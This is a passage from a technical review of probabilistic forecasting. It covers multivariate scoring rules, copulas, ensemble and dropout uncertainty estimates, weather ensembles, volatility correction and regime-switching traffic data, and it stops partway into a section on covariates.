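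Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often the scores detect such errors. In one experiment they fitted a model to solar power data, treated it as the truth, and distorted its forecasts in three ways. They also computed how much profit an operator would lose by using each distorted forecast to choose which plants to run and how much power to promise. The table gives the probability that each score detects the error with 30 test periods, where 0.05 is no better than chance.

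| Error in the forecast | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The average CRPS cannot detect missing correlations because it scores each value separately. The energy and variogram scores detected them here, where the correlations were strong. In simulations with weaker correlations, chosen so that the exact likelihood would detect their absence 80% of the time, each score detected it only about a quarter of the time.

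Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects errors in forecast dependence. Pinson and Tastu (2013) found that the score hardly changed when the forecast correlation was wrong. Ziel and Berk reply that the size of the change is the wrong criterion, because a small but consistent difference can still be statistically clear. In their simulations, the energy score detected these errors comparably well. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that, on financial data, the energy score generally discriminated worst of the scores compared, while the variogram score with p = 0.5 led to the wrong model least often.

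These findings are compatible if the energy score needs strong correlations or many test periods. Marcotte and colleagues note that studies commonly use only seven test periods from the electricity data, each with 8,880 values to forecast, although the dataset has 5,790 time points. They recommend many more test periods and samples. Ziel and Berk propose multiplying a score for the individual distributions by a score for the copula. The product is strictly proper for continuous data.

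### How much modelling the dependence helps

Two studies from autumn 2026 separate the effect of dependence from the quality of the individual forecasts. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks with several series each. They kept the 100 values at each step of each series fixed and changed only which values were joined into one path.

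The methods tested were Gaussian copulas and the Schaake shuffle. The copulas linked steps, series, or both, and the links were estimated from the history. The Schaake shuffle, which comes from weather forecasting, copies the order of high and low values from past stretches of the data. The table shows the percentage improvement over independent draws.

| Links added | Energy score | Variogram score across series | Variogram score across steps | CRPS of the overall mean | CRPS of the overall maximum |
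|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps | 2.7 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Between series | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Both | 2.5 | 4.7 | 21.6 | 6.6 | 26.1 |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.8 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 5.8 | 21.3 |

Modelling the links between steps matters most, especially for forecasts of the maximum, which independent draws tend to exaggerate. The energy score was barely sensitive to links between series. Modelling those links also helped less reliably. The combined copula improved the variogram score across steps on all 14 datasets, but across series on only 11.

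Assuming a fixed, high correlation ρ between neighbouring steps recovered much of the improvement across time steps, and Choi and colleagues could not establish that estimating ρ from each history did better. They did not test whether the forecast paths lead to better decisions. Past correlations are also only a stand-in for the correlations of future errors.

PathFM learns the dependence instead of adding it afterwards. Yao and colleagues built a benchmark of 94 tasks that averages six scores: the energy score, an energy score for changes between steps, the variogram score, and the CRPS of the total, of the maximum and of the time a series first crosses a threshold. For models that return only quantiles, they tried several ways to construct paths and used the best.

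PathFM scored 0.546 and TimesFM-3 with a simple copula scored 0.545 (higher is better), a difference that is not statistically significant. Chronos-2 with a copula scored 0.527, and Sundial, which generates its own paths, scored 0.401. Good forecasts for each step plus a simple copula can therefore match a model built to generate paths. The comparison somewhat favours the quantile models, because the copula was chosen using the benchmark's own results.

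Learning the dependence between steps still improves the paths. When Yao and colleagues kept PathFM's values at every step but replaced the dependence between them with a copula estimated from the history, the paths became significantly worse. PathFM's largest lead over TimesFM-3 came on tasks with only 64 past values, too few to estimate a correlation well. Generating paths has also become faster. Yao and colleagues trained a second version of PathFM to reproduce the many-step sampling process in one or two sampling steps, and it produces 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on a single mid-range graphics processor.

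## Uncertainty about the model itself

The forecasters described so far are single trained networks. Each learned its predictive distribution from its training data, and that distribution does not account for the possibility that the network's weights are wrong. Estimating this uncertainty takes several networks or a substitute that needs less computation.

Because a network learns its spread from its training errors, that spread can be far too small on inputs unlike the training data. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, tested this on California housing data. They kept the rows with the most extreme values of two important inputs out of training and put them in the test set. A single network's typical error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54, a squared error of 0.29, but its average predicted variance rose only to 0.044.

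A foundation model is a partial exception. Because it is pretrained on many different series, its learned spread can include uncertainty about how a new series behaves, but that spread still leaves out uncertainty about the model's weights.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose we train S networks, and network s forecasts a mean μₛ and a variance σₛ². If we treat each network as equally likely to be right, the variance of the outcome is

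total variance = (1/S) Σ σₛ² + (1/S) Σ (μₛ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement about the mean, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Take three networks that forecast the ice cream shop's sales on an ordinary Saturday and on the day of the town's first street festival.

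| | Ordinary Saturday | Festival Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 98, 100, 102 | 100, 130, 160 |
| Standard deviations | 8, 10, 12 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Average variance (aleatoric) | 102.7 | 102.7 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 2.7 | 600 |
| Total variance | 105.3 | 702.7 |
| Total standard deviation | 10.3 | 26.5 |

Each of these networks would give equally wide intervals on both days, so only the disagreement between them shows that the festival forecast is doubtful.

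The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how we measure uncertainty. Fishkov and colleagues derive a split from each proper score. With the CRPS, the aleatoric part for normal forecasts is the average standard deviation divided by √π. On the festival day, disagreement between networks accounts for 63% of the uncertainty under the CRPS split and 85% under the variance split. The variance split also misses disagreement about spread, so its epistemic part is zero if two networks forecast the same mean but variances of 1 and 4.

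More training records reduce epistemic uncertainty on average, while an extra input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by explaining variation that previously looked like noise (Chen and Yu, 2026, *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*). On data from a wind turbine, adding current and recent wind speed to the power history cut the estimated noise variance of a five-network ensemble by about 63%.

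### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained on all the data from different random initial weights. The forecast is the average of their predictive distributions. Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much computation to train and run. In simulations with up to 40 networks, *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) found that most of the improvement came from the first 10 and very little after 20.

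BatchEnsemble is a smaller design in which the networks share most of their weights. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 shared weights, and each network adds only 96 numbers that rescale the inputs and outputs and shift the result. Blørstad and colleagues compared it with a deep ensemble of ten networks, dropout and a single network on monthly US electricity production and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. BatchEnsemble's forecasts were the most accurate on both series, closely followed by the deep ensemble's, while dropout and the single network were the least accurate. On the temperature series, the single network's errors were larger on forecasts with lower estimated uncertainty.

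Ensembles can also overstate uncertainty. On the shifted housing data, the deep ensemble's typical error was 0.18, or 0.03 when squared, but its average predicted variance was 0.417, about 13 times the squared error. A few rows with extreme disagreement among the ensemble's members may account for much of that average.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when forecasting, so each run uses a different random subset of the network. The variance of the predictions across runs serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method requires training and storing only one network, but each forecast takes many runs.

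Uber was an early user of Monte Carlo dropout. In *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, Zhu and Laptev (2017) forecast the next day's completed trips in eight North American cities from the previous 28 days. An encoder summarised the 28 days, and a prediction network combined that summary with external features such as holidays. They randomly switched off 5% of the units in each layer and tested the forecasts over eight months.

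| Sources of spread | Average coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network | 78.2% |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% |
| Both, plus a noise term | 95.2% |

The noise term was the average squared error on four months of held-out data, so it was the same for every day. Differences in interval width between days so came only from dropout, and New Year's Eve had the widest intervals of six holidays. The company used the intervals to find faults in its services. On 100 metrics with 17 known anomalies, this method detected all 17, with 4 false alarms. A few hundred runs of the network took under ten milliseconds per metric.

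Zhu and Laptev attribute the gain from dropout in the encoder to better handling of unfamiliar patterns. The coverage figures are weak evidence for this explanation, because adding randomness to more layers also widens the intervals for familiar inputs. If the errors were normal, coverage of 90.6% without a noise term would mean dropout alone produced a spread about 85% as large as the actual errors. Some of that spread probably made up for the missing noise term.

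The modeler chooses the dropout rate. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, point out that with a fixed rate the spread cannot respond to the amount of training data, though an epistemic estimate should.

### Bayesian weights and Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. In Bayes by Backprop, a common approximation, training fits a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Each forecasting run then draws a new set of weights.

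A Bayesian last layer limits this to the final step. Developers train the network as usual and freeze everything before the last layer, which turns the network's internal features φ into a forecast by a weighted sum. For normal noise with a known variance σ² and a normal prior on the weights, the uncertainty of a weighted sum has an exact formula:

variance = σ² + φᵀCφ

Here C is the covariance matrix of the last layer's weights, computed from the training data. If the network has a single feature whose weight has a standard deviation of 0.4, a feature value of 5 adds (0.4 × 5)² = 4 to the variance, and a value of 50 adds 400. The formula averages over all possible last layers, so each forecast needs only one run of the network and one matrix multiplication.

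However, the frozen layers might map an unfamiliar input to ordinary feature values, and the variance would then stay small. A related experiment by Blørstad and colleagues also suggests that the earlier layers matter. They applied BatchEnsemble to only the last layers of a ten-layer network on a synthetic regression task, and versions with fewer than eight BatchEnsemble layers did significantly worse.

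### Averaging densities or averaging quantiles

There are two common ways to combine the networks' distributions. Averaging densities gives a mixture, as if we picked a network at random and drew from its forecast. Averaging quantiles takes the mean of the networks' 0.1 quantiles, then of their 0.2 quantiles, and so on. The two combined distributions have the same mean but can differ greatly in width.

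| 80% interval for the shop | Ordinary Saturday | Festival Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Density average | 87 to 113 | 96 to 166 |
| Quantile average | 87 to 113 | 117 to 143 |

If the networks' forecasts are normal, averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the average of the networks' standard deviations. Disagreement among the networks about the mean does not increase this standard deviation, so the epistemic term disappears.

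Even so, averaging quantiles often scores better than averaging densities. Schulz and Lerch explain that averaging the densities of calibrated forecasts gives a distribution that is too wide. In a simulation with normal noise, quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between a single network and the perfect forecast, while density averaging closed at most 2.5%. With skewed noise, density averaging did better for the networks that predicted normal distributions, which cannot represent the skew.

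Both simulations drew their test cases from the same distribution as the training data, so they provide little evidence about days like the festival. The quantile average can be too narrow if the individual forecasts are too narrow. This is the main warning in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), which proposes a compromise between the two averages.

### Weather ensembles

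Weather services have run ensembles for decades. They repeat a physical simulation from slightly different estimates of the current atmosphere, and often also vary the simulation. To check an ensemble, they divide its spread by the error of its mean. The ratio should be about 1 if the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble. If the errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals cover about 87% of outcomes when the ratio is 0.93 and about 68% when it is 0.60.

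Several neural weather models now train directly on the CRPS of a small ensemble, much as engression does. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a CRPS-trained ensemble had a spread-skill ratio closer to 1 than a diffusion ensemble did for most variables, and the diffusion ensemble was consistently too narrow. By contrast, *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that ensembles from GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model, were mostly too wide.

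Two recent systems separate the sources of spread. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, built Pangu-Bayes, which produces an ensemble in three steps:

1. It draws eight sets of network weights from a learned distribution.
2. For each set, it runs six forecasts and adds a random disturbance to the atmospheric state at every six-hour step. A second network sets the size and pattern of the disturbances from the two latest states.
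3. It computes the variance among the six forecasts for each set of weights and averages it over the eight sets, which gives the part due to the state. The variance among the eight group averages is the part due to the weights.

Almeida and colleagues adapted Aardvark, a model that forecasts directly from raw observations. They added learned noise to the encoder, which estimates the current state of the atmosphere, and dropout to the part that steps the forecast forward. Seven noise draws, with seven dropout runs for each, give 49 forecasts. Training on the CRPS also made the average forecast 11% more accurate.

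| Ensemble | Spread divided by error |
|---|---|
| Aardvark with noise and dropout | 0.60 for the starting state, 1.03 at day 1, 0.93 at day 10 |
| European Centre's physical ensemble, same test | 1.24 at day 1, later just above 1 |
| FourCastNet 3 | near 1, but too narrow from 24 to 200 hours |
| Pangu-Bayes | near 1 for surface temperature at short to medium range, below 1 for winds at several lead times |

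Despite its good ratio at day 1, the Aardvark ensemble's CRPS that day was 71% worse than that of the physical ensemble.

Hu and colleagues compared perturbing the state with varying the model's weights in forecasts of tropical cyclones. Perturbing the state gave a better track for at least one starting time in 69 of 88 cyclones, but that criterion is easy to meet. If the two methods were equally good and each cyclone had five independent starting times, 97% of cyclones would meet it by chance. In a subset of forecasts, perturbing the state cut the track error by 29%, but the researchers acknowledge that they chose the subset because it showed such differences. Varying the weights usually gave a wider spread, but it was not the more useful method for forecasting tracks.

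### Checking the split

No one observes epistemic uncertainty, so there is no direct record to compare an estimate with. Chen and Yu's turbine forecasts show how much this matters. Three methods forecast power ten minutes ahead from the previous 100 minutes. (MC-DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units.)

| Method | CRPS | Coverage of 90% intervals | Epistemic share of variance |
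|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.0217 | 94.8% | 0.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0218 | 95.5% | 3.6% |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.0231 | 95.5% | 8.4% |

The forecasts are almost equally good, but their epistemic shares differ by a factor of 26, and neither the score nor the coverage shows which is right. The estimate also depends on training length. With a tenth of the records and wind speed as an input, training Bayes by Backprop four times as long cut its epistemic variance to about a fiftieth without any new data, and coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 95.2% to 85.5%.

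One test is to change the available information and check whether the right term changes. Almeida and colleagues withheld the most influential satellite instrument from their model. The variance from the encoder rose by 66% to 84% over days 1 to 4, while the variance from dropout changed by at most about 10%, which is consistent with the intended interpretation. But the encoder supplied only 13% of the total variance at day 1, and the total changed by no more than 4%, so the width of the forecast alone would hardly have revealed that the instrument was missing. In a version with separately trained parts, the encoder's share at day 1 was 25%, so the division depends on the training procedure as well as on the weather.

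Simulated data allow a stricter test because the true noise is known. They also expose a second problem, which is that networks can agree on a wrong answer. The expected squared error of a network drawn at random from the ensemble is

true noise + variance of the networks' means + (average mean − true mean)²

Comparing the networks with one another cannot reveal the last term. Chen and Yu used Bayes by Backprop to fit 100 points from a noisy curve, and the sampled networks all missed the height of its last peak. The squared error of their average was about 20 times their epistemic variance. The estimated noise variance included this shared error and was 11.1 instead of the true 3.1.

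The total variance of 11.5 was still close to the actual squared error of about 12.0. The forecast was therefore usable for prediction intervals, but it would have misled someone deciding whether to collect more data, because it wrongly treated most of the uncertainty as irreducible.

Outside the range of the training data, even the total uncertainty was too small. Chen and Yu trained all three methods on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and tested them between 10 and 15, where the true curve turns upward but all three methods' predictions continued downward. The networks disagreed more there than within the training range, but not nearly enough to reflect the error, and the 90% intervals covered only 30% to 35% of outcomes.

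Making the networks in an ensemble less alike can reduce the errors they share. Besher and colleagues describe ensembles whose members differ in architecture or training settings as well as in initial weights. But if all the members train on the same records, they all lack any evidence missing from those records.

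## Calibration on noisy and changing data

A forecaster learns how wide its intervals should be from past data, so the intervals can become miscalibrated when the data change. Three common kinds of change cause different errors.

| Change | Example | What the forecast gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility clustering: large random moves tend to follow large ones | Share prices in a financial crisis | The width |
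| Level break: the average jumps and stays at its new value | A shop's sales after a rival closes | The centre at first, then often the width |
| Regime switching: the series moves between distinct states | Motorway speeds before and during a jam | The shape |

### Instance normalisation

Many forecasters rescale every context by its own mean and spread before the network reads it. Kim and colleagues proposed the standard method, reversible instance normalisation, in 2021. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) divides it into four steps:

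1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the context.
2. Subtract μ from every value and divide by σ.
3. Run the network on the rescaled values, which gives a forecast z on the same scale.
4. Return μ + σz.

Some versions add a learned rescaling before the network and undo it afterwards (*An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, 2024). A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero when the context is flat.

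For a network that returns quantiles, the last step ties the interval's width to the recent past:

width of the 80% interval = σ × (z at level 0.9 − z at level 0.1)

If the ice cream shop's recent sales have mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the network returns −1.28 and 1.28, the interval runs from 81 to 119 tubs. If another shop's sales follow the same pattern with a standard deviation of 30, the network receives the same input and its interval runs from 62 to 138. A noisier series therefore gets a wider interval even if the training data contained nothing on that scale.

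However, σ measures all the variation in the context, including weekly cycles, trends and old jumps, and it gives old values as much weight as new ones. Suppose a context has 250 values, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first 200 and 3 in the last 50. Then σ is 1.61. If the network returned ±1.645, the right 90% interval for steady noise, multiplying by σ would give ±2.65, which would cover only 62% of outcomes while the noise stays at its recent level. To cover 90%, the network has to return ±3.06. It can learn to infer the current noise level and widen its interval, because the greater scatter at the end of the context is still visible after rescaling.

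Subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread also leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, so if the values in a context have a two-peaked distribution, they still have one afterward. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that the transformation only has to be reversible, so it can be non-linear. Chronos-2, for example, uses the inverse hyperbolic sine.

### Volatility clustering

In *ProbRes* (2026), Wang, Zhang and Wang illustrate clustering with a simple model in which each value depends on the size of the one before:

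X(t) = ε(t) × √(1 + 0.5 X(t−1)²)

where ε is standard normal noise. The long-run variance is 2, but the variance of the next value is 1 after a value of 0 and 9 after a value of 4. A forecast that always states a variance of 2 is too wide after quiet steps and far too narrow after large ones.

Average coverage can be correct despite this error. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 for 80% of the time and 3 for the other 20%. A constant band of ±2.37 around a correct mean then covers 90% of outcomes overall, but 98% in calm periods and 57% in volatile ones. The volatile periods contain 86% of the misses. Covering 90% of outcomes in each period takes bands of ±1.64 in calm periods and ±4.93 in volatile ones. Averaged over time, these are ±2.30, slightly narrower than the constant band.

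Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* (ICLR 2026 workshop) reports that several foundation models systematically under-cover in high-volatility periods, although their average coverage is close to nominal. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) forecast daily bike rentals in Washington with Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5. Over the whole test period, the 80% intervals for the first four steps covered 78% to 80% of outcomes. But the errors were much larger in summer, when demand peaks, and coverage fell below 60% in some stretches of 100 consecutive forecasts.

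### Correcting the width with a volatility model

Economists have modelled changing variance since the 1980s. In the most common model, GARCH(1,1), the next variance depends on the last squared error and the last variance:

s(t)² = ω + a × e(t−1)² + b × s(t−1)²

where e is the error and ω, a and b are numbers estimated from the data. Cho and Matteson apply this model to a foundation model's errors, without changing the foundation model itself:

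1. Summarise the predicted quantiles by one standard deviation, that of the normal distribution that fits them best around the point forecast.
2. Divide each past forecast error by the standard deviation stated for that forecast. If the stated widths were right, these standardised errors would have a standard deviation of 1 at all times.
3. Fit a GARCH-type model to the standardised errors and forecast s, the factor by which the next error is likely to exceed the stated spread.
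4. Multiply the stated standard deviation by s and build the interval from that, using an error distribution estimated from the same data.

With ω = 0.05, a = 0.1 and b = 0.85, the long-run s is 1. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 10 tubs, its 80% interval is ±12.8 tubs, assuming normal errors. Starting from s = 1, a standardised error of 3 raises s to 1.34 and widens the next interval to ±17.2 tubs. An error of 6 would instead raise s to 2.12 and widen the interval to ±27.2 tubs. The extra variance is then expected to shrink by 5% per step.

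A GARCH interval widens more after a larger error, whereas quantile tracking, a conformal method, widens its interval by the same amount after any miss. Cho and Matteson prove that after a large enough jump in volatility, the GARCH interval is closer to the correct one than quantile tracking's is at the first forecast after the first large error. The proof covers only that forecast, and no method that relies on past errors can widen the interval before the first large error.

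They tested the correction on four daily or similar series. For each run of 100 consecutive forecasts, they measured how far coverage was from 80%, then took the root mean square of those gaps. Even perfectly calibrated intervals would score about 0.04 if their misses were independent. The table shows results for TimesFM-2.5 at steps 1 to 4.

| Series | Local coverage error, before → after | Average coverage, before → after | Change in typical width |
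|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.073 → 0.045 | 78% → 82% | +10% |
| Colorado River flow | 0.094 → 0.062 | 81% → 81% | −13% |
| New York electricity demand | 0.103 → 0.048 | 72% → 79% | +19% |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 0.089 → 0.063 | 76% → 78% | +8% |

The river data give the clearest evidence that tracking volatility helps, because average coverage was already correct and the correction still made local coverage steadier, with narrower intervals. On electricity demand, more than half of the squared local error came from intervals that were too narrow on average, which a constant widening would also have fixed.

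The benefit shrinks at longer horizons. At steps 9 to 16, the local error hardly changed for bike rentals (0.080 to 0.077) and nitrogen dioxide (0.092 to 0.090), though it still fell from 0.167 to 0.062 for electricity. A GARCH forecast reverts to the long-run variance as the horizon grows, so it is less informative about distant steps. At the 95% level, the correction also depends more on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

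ProbRes replaces the GARCH formula with a second network. The first network forecasts the mean, and the second forecasts the logarithm of the first network's squared errors. Taking logarithms turns volatility multiplied by noise into a sum, so any ordinary forecasting network can learn the volatility part. The method then divides past errors by the predicted volatility, draws from these rescaled errors at random, and multiplies each draw by the volatility predicted for the next step. Repeating this along the horizon gives complete sample paths without assuming a normal or Student-t distribution, though the method does assume that the rescaled errors keep the same distribution over time.

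With PatchTST, a transformer, the volatility method's 90% intervals on exchange rates had an average coverage error of 0.035, against 0.104 for a quantile-trained version. On an S&P 500 industrial index, the coverage errors are misleading. A method that resampled the raw errors, as if volatility were constant, had a coverage error of 0.013, better than the volatility method's 0.024. But its interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty that grows with the distance of each miss, was worse (5.54 against 5.17, lower is better). A band of constant width would produce this combination of good average coverage and badly placed misses. Ordinary quantile training scored 5.22 on the same index, so modelling volatility separately improved the score by only about 1%.

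### Bank risk limits

Banks use value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. It is the 0.01 quantile of the daily return, so it depends on the lower tail of the distribution, which matters in a crisis. In *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?*, Jheng, Tak and colleagues (2026) forecast it for five stock indices and five exchange rates in Central and Eastern Europe, over about 2,000 trading days from 2018 to 2025. For Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, they fitted a Student-t distribution to only the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and read the 0.01 quantile off the fitted curve.

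Averaged over the ten series, losses exceeded Chronos-2's limit on 1.09% of days, compared with 1.56% for GJR-GARCH, a GARCH variant in which losses can raise volatility more than equal gains. But Chronos-2's rate ranged from 0.48% on three exchange rates to 2.49% on the Prague stock index, about two and a half times the planned rate. Moirai 2.0's rate on the euro against the Romanian leu was 4.04%.

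The breaches also clustered around the start of the pandemic in March 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Losses should exceed the limit on two or three scattered days a year, but they exceeded it repeatedly in the same weeks, when the bank could least afford them.

A second test measured the size of the losses beyond the 2.5% limit. On average, they added up to 1.71 times what Chronos-2's forecasts implied and 1.44 times what GJR-GARCH's implied. Jheng and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected foundation models systematically underestimate tail losses. But Chronos-2's average depends heavily on one series, where its ratio was about 8. Over the other nine, its ratio averages almost exactly 1. GJR-GARCH underestimated the losses on all ten series, with ratios between 1.17 and 1.67.

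### Level breaks and other simulated changes

With real data, the true distribution and the time of a change are rarely known, and a foundation model may have been trained on the same data. To avoid both problems, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine known processes and four context lengths from 24 to 200 values. They forecast 12 steps ahead with TimesFM-3 and with classical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, using software that automatically selects the form of each classical model.

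Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes at every context length. For individual combinations of process and context length, coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Coverage typically differed from 80% by 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for ARIMA and 10.1 for exponential smoothing. The table gives coverage by process, averaged over the context lengths.

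| Process | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-Bolt | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level break | 86% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Clustered volatility | 81% | 81% | 76% | 83% |
| Intermittent demand | 82% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Growth that levels off | 85% | 97% | 83% | 77% |
| Random drift with an upward trend | 70% | 72% | 71% | 62% |

Some series are hard for every method. ARIMA can represent the process in the last row exactly, but its intervals were still too narrow.

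In the level-break process, the average jumps by 20 units after 70% of the context, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Plain instance normalisation makes such a series look very volatile. If the level is 100 before the jump and 120 after, the context has mean 106 and standard deviation 9.4. A network that returned its usual ±1.28 in normalised units would give an 80% interval of ±12, where ±2.6 is enough. To get it right, the network must treat the jump as a one-off event and place the forecast 1.49 context standard deviations above the context mean, with an interval of only ±0.27. TimesFM-3 uses a variant of this normalisation that also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending inputs.

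The classical methods had the same difficulty. A single error of 20 adds as much to a sum of squared errors as 100 errors of 2, so the break inflates the estimated noise. The classical methods' intervals covered 97% to 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. Its interval score, averaged over the context lengths, was 4.55, against 7.13 for the best classical method. Its point forecasts were only slightly better with 48 or 96 past values, and slightly worse than those of exponential smoothing with 24 or 200, so its advantage came almost entirely from its narrower intervals.

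The jump always happened before the forecast began, so the test measures how well a method adapts after a break. No method could have used these series to predict a jump within the forecast horizon, and an interval that has correctly narrowed to ±2.6 would miss the first outcome after the next jump by a wide margin.

TimesFM-3's average coverage of 81% on the process with clustered volatility is weak evidence about its coverage in turbulent periods. Ebrahim and colleagues did not report calm and volatile stretches separately, and a band of constant width could reach the same average. The clustering was also fairly mild, with the noise variance typically differing from its mean by about 50%.

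For intermittent demand, nominal coverage can be a misleading target. In this process, nothing sells in about 70% of periods, and in the rest sales are 1 plus a random count that averages 4. The interval between the true 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, 0 to 6, contains 94% of outcomes because so many outcomes are exactly 0. TimesFM-3's interval covered 82%, which is close to the nominal 80% but well below 94%. Its predicted quantiles also crossed in 32% to 46% of the forecast steps.

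TimesFM-3's pinball loss on these series was about 15% lower than that of the classical methods, whose normal distributions assign probability to negative sales. But using the deciles of past sales as the forecast gave a slightly lower loss than TimesFM-3 at every context length. In this process each period is independent of the last, so past frequencies are nearly all there is to learn. The ranking could differ for demand that rises, falls or comes in bursts.

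Longer forecasts were less reliable. When Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 steps, TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 79% over the first 12 steps to 76% over the last 24, and ARIMA's fell from 76% to 72%. For growth that had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, even with 200 past values as input. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline. Repeating the last value would have been far more accurate. The experiment cannot show why the models behaved this way.

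TimesFM-3 made a related error on real economic data from January 2025 to June 2026, after its documented training data end. Its 80% intervals covered 84% of outcomes across 101 monthly US series. But for a few series, including short-term interest rates after the 2024 cuts, it forecast that a recent trend would continue much further than it did. A run of cuts can be the start of a long decline or a completed adjustment, and it may not be possible to tell which from the history of one series.

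### Switches between traffic regimes

When a series can move between distinct states, the right predictive distribution may have two peaks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, studied motorway speeds recorded every five minutes in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. At sensors prone to congestion, speeds cluster near 18 and 65 miles per hour and rarely fall between 30 and 40. Traffic on the edge of a jam will probably either keep flowing or become congested, so a forecast of 40 matches neither likely outcome.

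They tested Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and the first generation of Moirai on such sensors, with 14 hours of context. They sorted the forecast periods into free flow (always above 55 miles per hour), congestion (always below 25) and transitions (everything else). In free flow, coverage of the 90% intervals was close to nominal. The table shows coverage in transitions one hour ahead.

| Area and model | Uncorrected | Width adjusted separately for each regime | Mixed with historical speeds |
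|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Chronos-T5 | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Los Angeles, Chronos-Bolt | 69% | 70% | 79% |
| Los Angeles, Moirai | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-T5 | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-Bolt | 55% | 58% | 71% |
| Bay Area, Moirai | 72% | 74% | 74% |

The figures overstate the miscalibration because the sorting uses the speeds that occurred. If a road has a 4% chance of breaking down within the hour, a perfect 90% interval contains only free-flow speeds and misses every breakdown. Even perfect forecasts would therefore cover less than 90% of speeds in transitions. A simple baseline, which draws from the speeds that followed similar current speeds at the same sensor in the past, gives a rough idea of the shortfall. It covered about 82% in both areas, far more than uncorrected Chronos-Bolt's 55% in the Bay Area.

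The November 2026 study of 14 models avoids this problem because it grouped forecasts by what the model predicted. In Seattle, when Chronos-T5-Small predicted a jam, traffic too often moved faster than the model's predicted range. We would expect this if the model gave too little probability to the road clearing.

To correct the shape, Wang and colleagues replaced some of each model's 100 samples with draws from the sensor's history, and replaced more when a switch looked likely from that history. The mixture raised coverage by 3 to 16 percentage points, but it made the intervals roughly 50% to 80% wider and needs past records for every sensor.

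They argue that adjusting the width alone cannot solve the problem, because an interval centred on 40 misses outcomes near 15 and 65. But a wide enough interval, such as 15 to 65, contains both humps, and the width adjustments probably gained little because they widened the intervals only slightly. The better argument for the mixture is that it can give the speeds in between a low probability. A dispatcher could then see that a trip will probably take either about 4 minutes or about 16, which a single wide interval does not show and coverage does not measure.

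A model can identify the two likely outcomes without being able to predict which one will occur. In Bay Area transitions, the point forecasts of all three models and the historical baseline were off by about 11 miles per hour on average. The models used only each sensor's own past speeds, and readings from sensors further along the road might give earlier warning of a jam.

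## How exogenous variables enter a forecaster and what they add

A forecaster cannot tell from a series' past values that next Thursday is a public holiday or that a cold front will arrive tomorrow. Covariates can supply that information, but only if the network's architecture lets them change its predictive distribution and the network has learned to use them.

### Routes from a covariate to the forecast

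| Route | Example | What reaches the forecast | Covariates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
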